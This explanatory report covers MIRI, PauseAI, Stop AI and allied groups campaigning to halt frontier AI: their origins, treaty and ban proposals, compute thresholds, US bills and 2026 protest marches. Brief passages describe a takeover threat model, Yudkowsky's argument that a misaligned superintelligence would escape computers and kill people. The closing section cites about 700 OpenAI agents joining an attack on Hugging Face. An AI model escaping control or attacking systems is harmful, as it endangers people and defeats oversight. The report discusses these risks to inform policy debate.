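# MIRI, PauseAI and the grassroots movement to halt AI

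## Who are MIRI, PauseAI and Stop AI, and how did each come to call for a halt?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PauseAI and Stop AI campaign to halt the development of the most capable AI systems. MIRI is an American research nonprofit. PauseAI is a network of mostly volunteer groups that began in the Netherlands and holds lawful protests. Stop AI is a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. All three fear that the race between companies to build more capable AI could kill everyone.

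In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published an op-ed in Time magazine demanding a worldwide shutdown of large AI projects. PauseAI formed two months later and Stop AI the following year. The op-ed most clearly changed MIRI itself, and there is little evidence that it gave rise to the two protest groups, despite the timing.

### MIRI before 2023

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. He examined that assumption and decided it was wrong. Around 2003, MIRI turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem, the problem of how to build an AI that does what its makers intend and cares about the people it affects.

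MIRI then changed its approach every few years, according to its 2024 strategy update. Until about 2012 the staff mostly tried to build communities of people who took existential risk seriously. From 2013 they worked on "Agent Foundations", a theoretical research programme, and from 2017 on a more engineering-heavy one. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that this last push had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and at the start of 2023 MIRI still had little idea how to avert the danger it saw.

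### The open letter and the op-ed

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, in mid-March 2023. Within two weeks the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

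The letter asked for less than some of the coverage implied. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in the field, along with Elon Musk and MIRI's Soares.

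Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In his reply, published in TIME on 29 March, he described the letter as published that day, though it is dated 22 March. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he believed they were understating the danger and "asking for too little to solve it". Soares did sign, which doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed about the risk, since someone can sign a request for a small improvement while thinking it far too small.

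In the op-ed, Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes after AI becomes smarter than people. Nobody can calculate the critical thresholds in advance, he wrote, so a lab could cross one without noticing. Humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, but this would take precision, preparation, new scientific insight and probably a different kind of AI from today's systems, whose workings are "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers. Without all that, the likely result is an AI that neither does what people want nor cares about them. It could harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. He compared fighting it to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". He also argued that such an AI would not stay confined to computers for long, since laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent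 by email.

More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and GPT-4, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everybody could take at least half as long. He argued that engineers could not learn from their failures as they normally do, because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive. He saw no plan at the leading labs that took this into account. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, in his view, had no plan at all. Many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them. Yudkowsky called this a collective action problem and concluded that the rest of humanity had to solve it.

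The case for a halt depends heavily on the claim that there is no second try. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, described the rival view in its *Should we pause AI development* (2024). He suspected that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes developers can reach safe AI by building a version, seeing where it goes wrong, fixing it and building the next. If that works all the way up to superhuman systems, shutting down all development would remove the main source of safety knowledge. Yudkowsky expected it to fail at the last step, in which case earlier successes offer little reassurance.

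From these premises Yudkowsky derived a list of measures:

- An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the computations that produce an AI model), with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would ideally have spared AI trained purely for biology, but was ready to drop that if it complicated matters.
- The shutdown of all large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train AI.
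- A ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, which would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient.
- Immediate multinational agreements, to keep the forbidden work from moving to another country.
- Tracking of every GPU sold.
- Enforcement against outsiders. If intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
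- Open diplomacy about the priorities behind all this. Preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

The airstrike sentence describes how states should enforce an international agreement. In notes added on 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky explained that he meant they should strike the datacenter even if its owner was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, not that they should use nuclear weapons first. He granted that his proposal was extraordinary, since most treaties bind only their signatories, and offered Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also called the policy an "ultimate last resort" that he did not expect anyone to adopt. Critics have nonetheless read the passage as a call for violence,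 and Yudkowsky was still answering that charge years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

Yudkowsky's op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, was the most visited page on Time's website for a week, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Readers argued over excerpts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. One had shown the article to four friends outside the field. The first thought it sensible to slow AI down drastically, given how seriously experts took the danger; the second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Another commenter worried that it would damage alignment researchers' credibility. The sharpest critic allowed that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but he put it below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane". The disagreement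 depends largely on that estimate, since few people would risk a nuclear war over a danger they consider unlikely.

### MIRI's turn to advocacy

The public responded more reasonably than MIRI's staff had expected, which helped change what they did. Yudkowsky wrote the op-ed on his own behalf and not as part of an official MIRI programme, though he wanted its text mirrored on MIRI's blog. Over the following months, MIRI's strategy moved toward the op-ed's position. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, ranked its priorities in the 2024 update. The first was policy work aimed at making it more likely that major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands far better what it is doing. The second was communications, mainly to support the policy work, and the third was research.

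Bourgon gave two reasons: MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and it had gained some hope that governments might act. That new hope came partly from the op-ed's reception, but also from public warnings by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and from a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The Senate majority leader opened a forum in the US Senate by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI's staff called public communication and policy change their "new top priority" in the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

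Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", though less unlikely than the alternatives. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new order of priorities. In a footnote to the update, she argued that research remained MIRI's real advantage over the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and lab decision-makers would do more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

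The shift has lasted. MIRI (2025) said in a fundraising appeal that technical research stopped being its main focus around 2022. By the time of the appeal, it had a communications team of about seven people, a governance team that had drafted an international agreement, and a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It still supported a small amount of alignment research.

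### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, near an event where Altman was due to speak. Meindertsma remembered seven people turning up. Nearly a year later he told Greenberg that the largest protest so far had drawn perhaps twenty, although the group's Discord chat server had about 800 members. The numbers have grown since. PauseAI UK counted around 300 people at a march it co-organised in London in February 2026, and described it as the largest protest ever held purely about the risks of AI.

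PauseAI is more like a federation than a single organisation. PauseAI Global coordinates the network, while national organisations run their own campaigns. PauseAI's *About Us* lists Maxime Fournes as chief executive of the global body, Meindertsma as chair of its board, and chapters in countries from Australia to Kenya. The two most prominent national groups are PauseAI US and PauseAI UK. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, runs PauseAI US, a nonprofit that she founded, according to Foom's *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads PauseAI UK. So Elmore does not necessarily speak for the groups in London or Utrecht.

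The open letter's role in PauseAI's origins is better documented. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) traces the group's name to the letter, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* credits it with the idea of a temporary pause. When Greenberg asked what a pause would involve, Meindertsma began with the letter, which had called for six months, but said PauseAI wanted a pause that lasts until developers can build AI that is "provably safe". He admitted he did not know how to define that standard.

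Dropping the six-month limit brought PauseAI closer to Yudkowsky's position. But the Future of Life Institute's letter already contained an open-ended condition, that nobody should build powerful systems without good reason to expect benefits and manageable risks, so Meindertsma could have found the idea there too. He could also have taken his proposal to track AI chip sales from either the letter or the op-ed, since both proposed some form of tracking. And while Yudkowsky's refrain was "Shut it all down", Meindertsma defended the pause as reversible, saying democratic societies could later "press play again".

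Yudkowsky's influence on PauseAI seems real but diffuse. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* quotes the op-ed alongside warnings by Hinton, Bengio and Stephen Hawking, and calls Yudkowsky the "conceptual father of the AI safety field". If that description is even roughly right, some of his thinking probably reached PauseAI's founders long before March 2023. Elmore and Miller both came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. Meindertsma had started to worry after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and told Greenberg that he had thought about the subject for some seven years before it upset him. GPT-4 changed that. Around its launch he cried every few days for about two months, a period he later compared to grief. GPT-4 had also prompted the letter and alarmed MIRI's staff,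 so it explains the timing of PauseAI's founding at least as well as the op-ed's influence does.

### Stop AI and its neighbours

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, and it grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media. According to PauseAI, as quoted in Transformer, the group formed because PauseAI's leaders had refused to let the two men carry out illegal direct actions. This is one side's account, but it fits what Stop AI did later. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares the group's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, climate groups known for civil disobedience, or openly and nonviolently breaking the law to make a political point.

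PauseAI and Stop AI split over methods more than over whether AI is dangerous, and they seem to have had little to do with each other since. Transformer reports that PauseAI co-organised a protest in 2024 with a man who later became notorious as a Stop AI member, while PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding. Both accounts can be true if the protest came before the split. Stop AI has also kept its distance from MIRI and has criticised Yudkowsky on social media. Stop AI expelled Kirchner late in 2025 after he allegedly assaulted a fellow member.

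Two other groups campaign on the same issue. Stop the AI Race is a newer protest group led by Michaël Trazzi. ControlAI, which grew out of Connor Leahy's AI startup Conjecture in 2023, lobbies politicians instead of holding demonstrations. Its best-known success is a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both houses of the British parliament.

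## What does each group demand, and how far do the demands agree?

MIRI, PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race all want companies to stop building more powerful AI. They agree less on who should make the companies stop and what would have to happen before work could resume. MIRI and PauseAI want a treaty with conditions for lifting it. Stop AI wants a permanent ban that starts in the United States, and Stop the AI Race wants a promise from the heads of the companies.

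### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's demand is the most detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold off superintelligence, potentially for decades. The agreement would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted.

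The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could legally train another model with that much compute, though people could keep using the existing ones. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

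Enforcement depends on the chips, which are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. The coalition would find existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies, and would track every new one. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored datacenter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Inside the datacenters, inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

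Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored training run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Home computers would eventually become dangerous too, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments monitoring those. So the agreement would prohibit research toward more capable general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful.

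In its article-by-article summary, MIRI puts an Executive Council in charge. The council would at first include only the United States and China, and would decide by unanimous consent. A technical body under it could update the thresholds. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and the world had strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up useful AI and America's technological lead, and that a government could abuse the monitoring. They consider the present course worse on that last point, because it could let perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence.

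### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training any AI more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI (2025) called the pause "temporary" and changed which models it would cover. The proposal now applies to any general-purpose model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. The FLOP limit is ten times MIRI's, but the exam criterion also covers smaller models that are just as capable.

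PauseAI's treaty would set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Large training runs and model releases would need its approval. Training could resume only if developers could guarantee safety, and only under strong democratic control. If the alignment problem proves unsolvable, PauseAI wants training never to resume. It would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman AI, even a safe one, or object to the values its makers gave it (PauseAI, 2026). MIRI mostly leaves such questions to world leaders.

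PauseAI wants to limit the publication of more efficient training methods and, if necessary, improvements to chips. In *Mitigating pause failures*, it also supports pausing work on algorithms, but admits that this would be harder to enforce because software is harder to trace than hardware.

### Stop AI's ban

Stop AI demands that governments permanently ban AGI, shut down all work on general-purpose AI, and destroy every existing model at or above GPT-4's level. Governments would start with models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, then lower the cap to 10¹² FLOP for all neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI.

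That second number looks like a mistake. Stop AI justifies it by comparing it to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's 80 teraFLOPS measures operations per second, while the cap limits total operations. An H100 performs 10¹² operations in a few thousandths of a second. Taken literally, the cap would outlaw nearly every neural network in use. Stop AI seems to accept much of this, since it talks of phasing out such systems slowly enough to avoid infrastructure collapse.

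Its other demands have little to do with extinction. It wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to let members of a profession vote to keep AI out of their work. It also wants a new American agency whose members must believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, which would make the agency unlikely to reverse the ban. It would win in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully. The name of its march on 14 November 2026, the "March for an AI Treaty", suggests it now wants an international agreement too.

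### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race addresses companies instead of governments. Stop The AI Race (2026) asked Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to promise publicly that they would halt their work on frontier models once all their competitors worldwide credibly did the same. Independent auditors would check that everyone kept the promise. The group had made the same request to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, in 2025, and he said in January 2026 that he would be open to it.

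The novelist Robin Sloan joined a later march because its demand was precise. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. But the demand is precise only about the promise, and includes no compute threshold or condition for starting again.

| | What stops | For how long | Who stops it | What ends the halt | Limits on research |
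|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Potentially decades | States, led by the US and China | A proven alignment field, expert consensus, controls on misuse | Yes, on work toward more capable general AI |
| PauseAI | Training of general AI above 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or 86% on MMLU | Until the conditions hold | States, through a treaty and an agency | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | Yes, on more efficient algorithms and their publication |
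| Stop AI | All general-purpose AI at GPT-4's level or above, old models included | For ever | Governments, the US first | Nothing | Yes, on all work toward general-purpose AI |
| Stop the AI Race | Development of frontier models | Unspecified | The companies, once all agree | Unspecified | Unspecified |

### A training run outside the agreement

Suppose a country that has signed no agreement starts a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount used to train gpt-oss-120B. At the speed assumed above, the run would take about 1,300 H100s three months. The chips would cost about $40 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford.

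MIRI's coalition would try to keep the country from getting the chips. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, only members may own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. If the country had them anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Scher and colleagues write that states could then turn to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. That phrase could cover sabotage or the airstrikes that Yudkowsky wrote about in 2023.

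The run is below PauseAI's FLOP limit, but a new model of that size would probably score above 86% on MMLU, so the pause would cover it. PauseAI lists many ways to detect such a run, but its 2024 and 2025 proposals don't explain what the other countries should do after detecting one. They rely on getting every country to join. Stop AI would also want the run stopped, and would rely on hardware controls and protest inside the country.

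The result under the conditional pause depends on who counts as a competitor. In March 2026 the wording was "every other lab in the world", so a single holdout would release everyone else from the promise. By July, according to Sloan, the wording was every other *major* lab, so a run this small might not count.

### Would it help to stop one company or one country?

Yudkowsky argues for a worldwide halt because he believes a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it or where. Several developers are close behind one another, so if the leader stopped, the next would build it a little later. That is why he allowed no exceptions in the op-ed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pause by the United States and China alone would last until the next competitor caught up,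 likely a couple of years.

This shows that a US slowdown would not be enough, but not that it would be useless. Scher and colleagues themselves think that even a five-year worldwide pause might reduce the risk substantially, so they see some value in delay. The value of six months depends on how long alignment would take. Six months is almost nothing compared with Yudkowsky's three decades or more, but it would matter far more if researchers needed only another year or two and the companies spent the time on safety. An American halt that came with a ban on chip exports might also last longer than six months.

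PauseAI takes a middle position. It wants individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are, but doesn't expect any country to hold back for long on its own. The usual worry about a halt in one country is that less careful developers elsewhere would take the lead.

The conditional pause avoids this problem because nobody has to stop alone. Company heads have already said encouraging things. Amodei said at Davos that he would agree with Hassabis to pause if coordination were possible, but he also argues that he can't slow down while geopolitical adversaries build the same technology. A public promise would make it harder for each of them to blame the others. But a single refusal would leave everyone free to continue, and the promise would not bind a company founded next year or a secret government project. Campbell (2026), in *SF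 protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, quotes Michaël Trazzi, the group's leader, as saying that once everyone agrees, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". Most of MIRI's draft tries to work out how to enforce a pause, which requires governments.

### Could states agree to a treaty?

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many people find PauseAI's global pause politically unpalatable, because AGI may still be far off and AI can do a lot of good in the meantime. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist yet. They propose starting with transparency measures and building up in stages, and they expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger.

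Supporters of a treaty usually cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which seeks binding international limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that states can cooperate when the stakes are high enough. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher points to the START agreements between Washington and Moscow, which did not require either side to trust the other's word.

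This is a good reply to the claim that rivals can never agree to limit a powerful technology, but a weaker one to doubts about whether the limits would hold. The notes to the draft treaty on the book's website credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but also list its failures: India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left. The world has so far survived these four extra nuclear powers, but on Yudkowsky's premises it would not survive one superintelligence, so an AI treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear one did. MIRI's unusually strict rules for non-members follow from that requirement.

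### Pause, halt or ban

The title of Yudkowsky's 2023 op-ed said that pausing AI was not enough, while in 2026 MIRI's website calls for an "international pause". The difference is mostly in wording. Yudkowsky rejected the six-month pause proposed in the open letter and wanted an indefinite one. Scher and colleagues use "halt" and "pause" interchangeably for a stop that could last decades.

The terms have softened somewhat, though. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down all the large GPU clusters, while the MIRI draft lets them keep running existing models under supervision. Scher and colleagues call this the more permissive choice and accept its main drawback, which is that a country that broke the agreement would already have the chips. They also state conditions for ending the halt.

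MIRI and Stop AI differ on whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues object to its premature creation and hope that it will benefit humanity "when eventually developed". Stop AI argues that nobody should build it, because no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe for ever. By that standard, no amount of alignment research could be enough. PauseAI is closer to MIRI, but its demand for a guarantee could be just as hard to meet. The disagreement would make little practical difference to new frontier training for the next decade or two, because all three groups want to stop it. It matters more for existing models, which MIRI would keep and Stop AI would destroy.

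### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also pursue international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

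The bill combines parts of the groups' demands. Its permanent ban resembles Stop AI's, and so does its definition, which includes AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. MIRI would call that AGI. The definition might cover products already on sale. Axios reports that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released a model, Astra, that OpenAI's president thought might qualify as AGI. The bill's temporary pause would be easier to end than MIRI's or PauseAI's, because ending it requires a working regulator, not evidence that anyone has solved alignment.

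The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Fortune names only individual supporters, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Sanders's office listed no endorsing organisations when it announced the bill, so it is unclear whether MIRI, PauseAI, Stop AI or Stop the AI Race formally back it.

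The same is true of Sanders's earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). His office announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, also without listing any endorsing groups. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI datacenters until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. But companies could keep training more capable models in the datacenters they already have. MIRI's draft would instead allow datacenters under supervision and forbid that training. Someone who mainly fears extinction could still support the moratorium as a way to slow the companies down, but it would not replace a limit on training.

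## How does MIRI work with protesters, and why has it not led marches of its own?

MIRI and PauseAI help each other informally. Each speaks well of the other's work, MIRI's president has spoken at a protest march, and a MIRI employee has lobbied Congress alongside PauseAI US. There is no public sign that the two groups have a formal alliance or that either funds the other. MIRI has offered to hold its own march in Washington, but only if 100,000 people first pledge to come, because it believes a small march could send the wrong message.

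### Links between MIRI and the protest groups

In August 2026 MIRI listed PauseAI, but not Stop AI, on its website among organisations "doing similar work". The listing was more a friendly gesture than a partnership, since it also includes METR, a research group that tests AI models.

PauseAI describes MIRI as a policy organisation whose proposals need public support, which PauseAI is trying to build. It borrows this division of labour from Bill Moyer, a strategist who argued that lasting movements need citizens who accept the cause, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions and rebels who force the issue from outside. PauseAI counts MIRI and ControlAI among the reformers and itself among the organisers.

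PauseAI's supporters gathered around the release of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025. In New York, 24 people joined a vigil in Union Square. *'If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies' AI Safety Vigil*, by the event's host, Fitzgerald, describes it as inspired by the book and parallel to PauseAI protests in other cities.

Soares, now MIRI's president, has also appeared at marches that other people organised. Before Stop the AI Race's march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, Trazzi (2026, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*) named him as part of a coalition that included people from PauseAI. When Trazzi announced the next march, on 11 July, he listed Soares among the "speakers from last time" and planned to have him back. The organisers of both marches asked company heads for a conditional pause, not for MIRI's treaty. So Soares is willing to speak at a march whose demand differs from MIRI's,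 and he presumably doesn't think that a march of a few hundred people does harm when someone else organises it.

The closest cooperation took place at PauseCon, a conference that PauseAI US held in Washington in April 2026. A MIRI employee who had worked on the book attended in a personal capacity and visited a congressional office with Felix De Simone, PauseAI US's organising director. The employee explained the danger and De Simone covered the policy. De Simone wished he had known about a chart of statements on AI by politicians of both parties when preparing the volunteers' folders. The employee resolved to share such material with allies more readily, which suggests that the two organisations had not routinely done so.

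MIRI and PauseAI raise money separately. MIRI aimed for $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser and raised just over $1.8 million. PauseAI's global body had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, and in June 2026 it warned that its money would run out in October.

### The march pledge

Visitors to the book's website can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the organisers will set a date only once 100,000 people have pledged, and will try to give at least a month's notice. If they don't reach that number, they will pursue other strategies. They chose this threshold because they think a huge march is influential, while a small one "can send the wrong message". By late May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and 1,896 had asked for updates.

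Raymond Arnold, who designed the page, has given the fullest defence of the idea. He doesn't speak for MIRI or take part in its decisions about the march. He was unsure whether small protests achieve anything, but thought 100,000 people in Washington would show politicians that fear of extinction is not a fringe concern. Anyone who spoke out, he argued, would then represent a large public.

He also expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000. He estimated that no city has more than a few thousand people who would come because they already worry about AI, so either march would have to draw in the wider public. That would mean asking famous people for big favours, and he didn't want to ask twice.

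Some of the people Arnold was trying to recruit disagreed. One proposed starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco, and pointed to the Moscow protests of 2011, where the first big rally showed people it was safe to join the next, larger one. Arnold replied that the first Moscow rally already had at least 50,000 people. Another critic mentioned Greta Thunberg, who began the school climate strikes alone, but admitted that nobody hears about the lone protests that fail.

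The pledge means nobody has to risk turning up to an empty march, but somebody still has to recruit the other 99,000 people. Groups that protest regularly get practice at that.

The wording probably holds it back as well. The pledge page says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Several people who favoured a halt said they weren't that certain, and one put the chance of that below half. Arnold agreed that such a large march would need a broader message, and expected a new slogan if the march became a priority. He had once suggested "Build an Off Switch" to MIRI.

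One commenter suspected that the pledge mainly gave MIRI an answer when people asked why it wasn't marching. That may be unfair, because MIRI also promotes the pledge on its main website. But Arnold himself described it as a low-effort option that MIRI might later decide to push hard, so it was hardly central to MIRI's strategy.

### The marches of 2026

PauseAI and Stop the AI Race did not wait for 100,000 people.

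| Date in 2026 | Place | Organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | PauseAI UK and others | About 300 |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 200 |
| 13 April | Washington | PauseAI US | Close to 100 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | Between 200 and 400 |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug | Hundreds |

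The growth has been clearest in London. Joseph Miller told Foot (2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*) that he was one of only two people who came to PauseAI UK's first protest in 2023. In September 2026 tens of thousands signed up within days, after warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade and news that AI agents had hacked companies.

On 21 November PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the turnout at around 1,000 and reports that PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far. *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (Haberler, 2026) mentions "hundreds". Either way, a small fraction of the people who had signed up in September marched. A pledge to march is a stronger commitment than joining a campaign online, but MIRI would probably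 still need well over 100,000 pledges to get 100,000 people to Washington.

PauseAI US's rally in Washington was smaller, but it came with lobbying. In *A future worth fighting for*, De Simone reports that dozens of volunteers from 18 states met with congressional offices to support a treaty. They also asked members to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction and to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by a Republican and a Democratic senator. The visiting MIRI employee found the staffers hard to read, and thought the rally attracted little attention from outsiders but helped the volunteers see themselves as people who stand up to Congress. If that's right, the conference did more good by training lobbyists than by gathering a crowd.

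Stop the AI Race has changed its target over the year. In September, after Amodei and Altman had both called for governments to help set the pace of development, Trazzi announced a march to San Francisco's city hall. This time the group demanded that the mayor and the city's board of supervisors declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city.

Not everyone who protests against AI wants a pause. The Freeze AI walkout of 20 October involved people beyond the groups described here. The London march of 5 December was mainly about the power of technology companies and the energy that datacentres use. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and harm to marginalised groups, and calls for democratic oversight and regulation, but doesn't mention extinction.

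### MIRI's own channels

MIRI puts most of its public effort into persuading people to support a worldwide halt, its communications objective since 2024. Marches could help, but so can briefings and books, and MIRI has more experience with those. In March 2026 it published research on how states could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement, which a government would want to know before signing one.

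The book has reached further than any of the marches. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary, lists admirers as different as the television host Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026, so the argument reached at least one legislator, though this doesn't show that it changed any votes.

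In November 2026 MIRI began an advertising campaign. Its website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. Visitors read that they have "accepted" that AI is escaping its makers' control, that nobody understands how it works and that it will very likely kill everyone. As evidence for the first claim, MIRI cites an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The site then asks visitors to sign a message to AI companies rejecting these terms.

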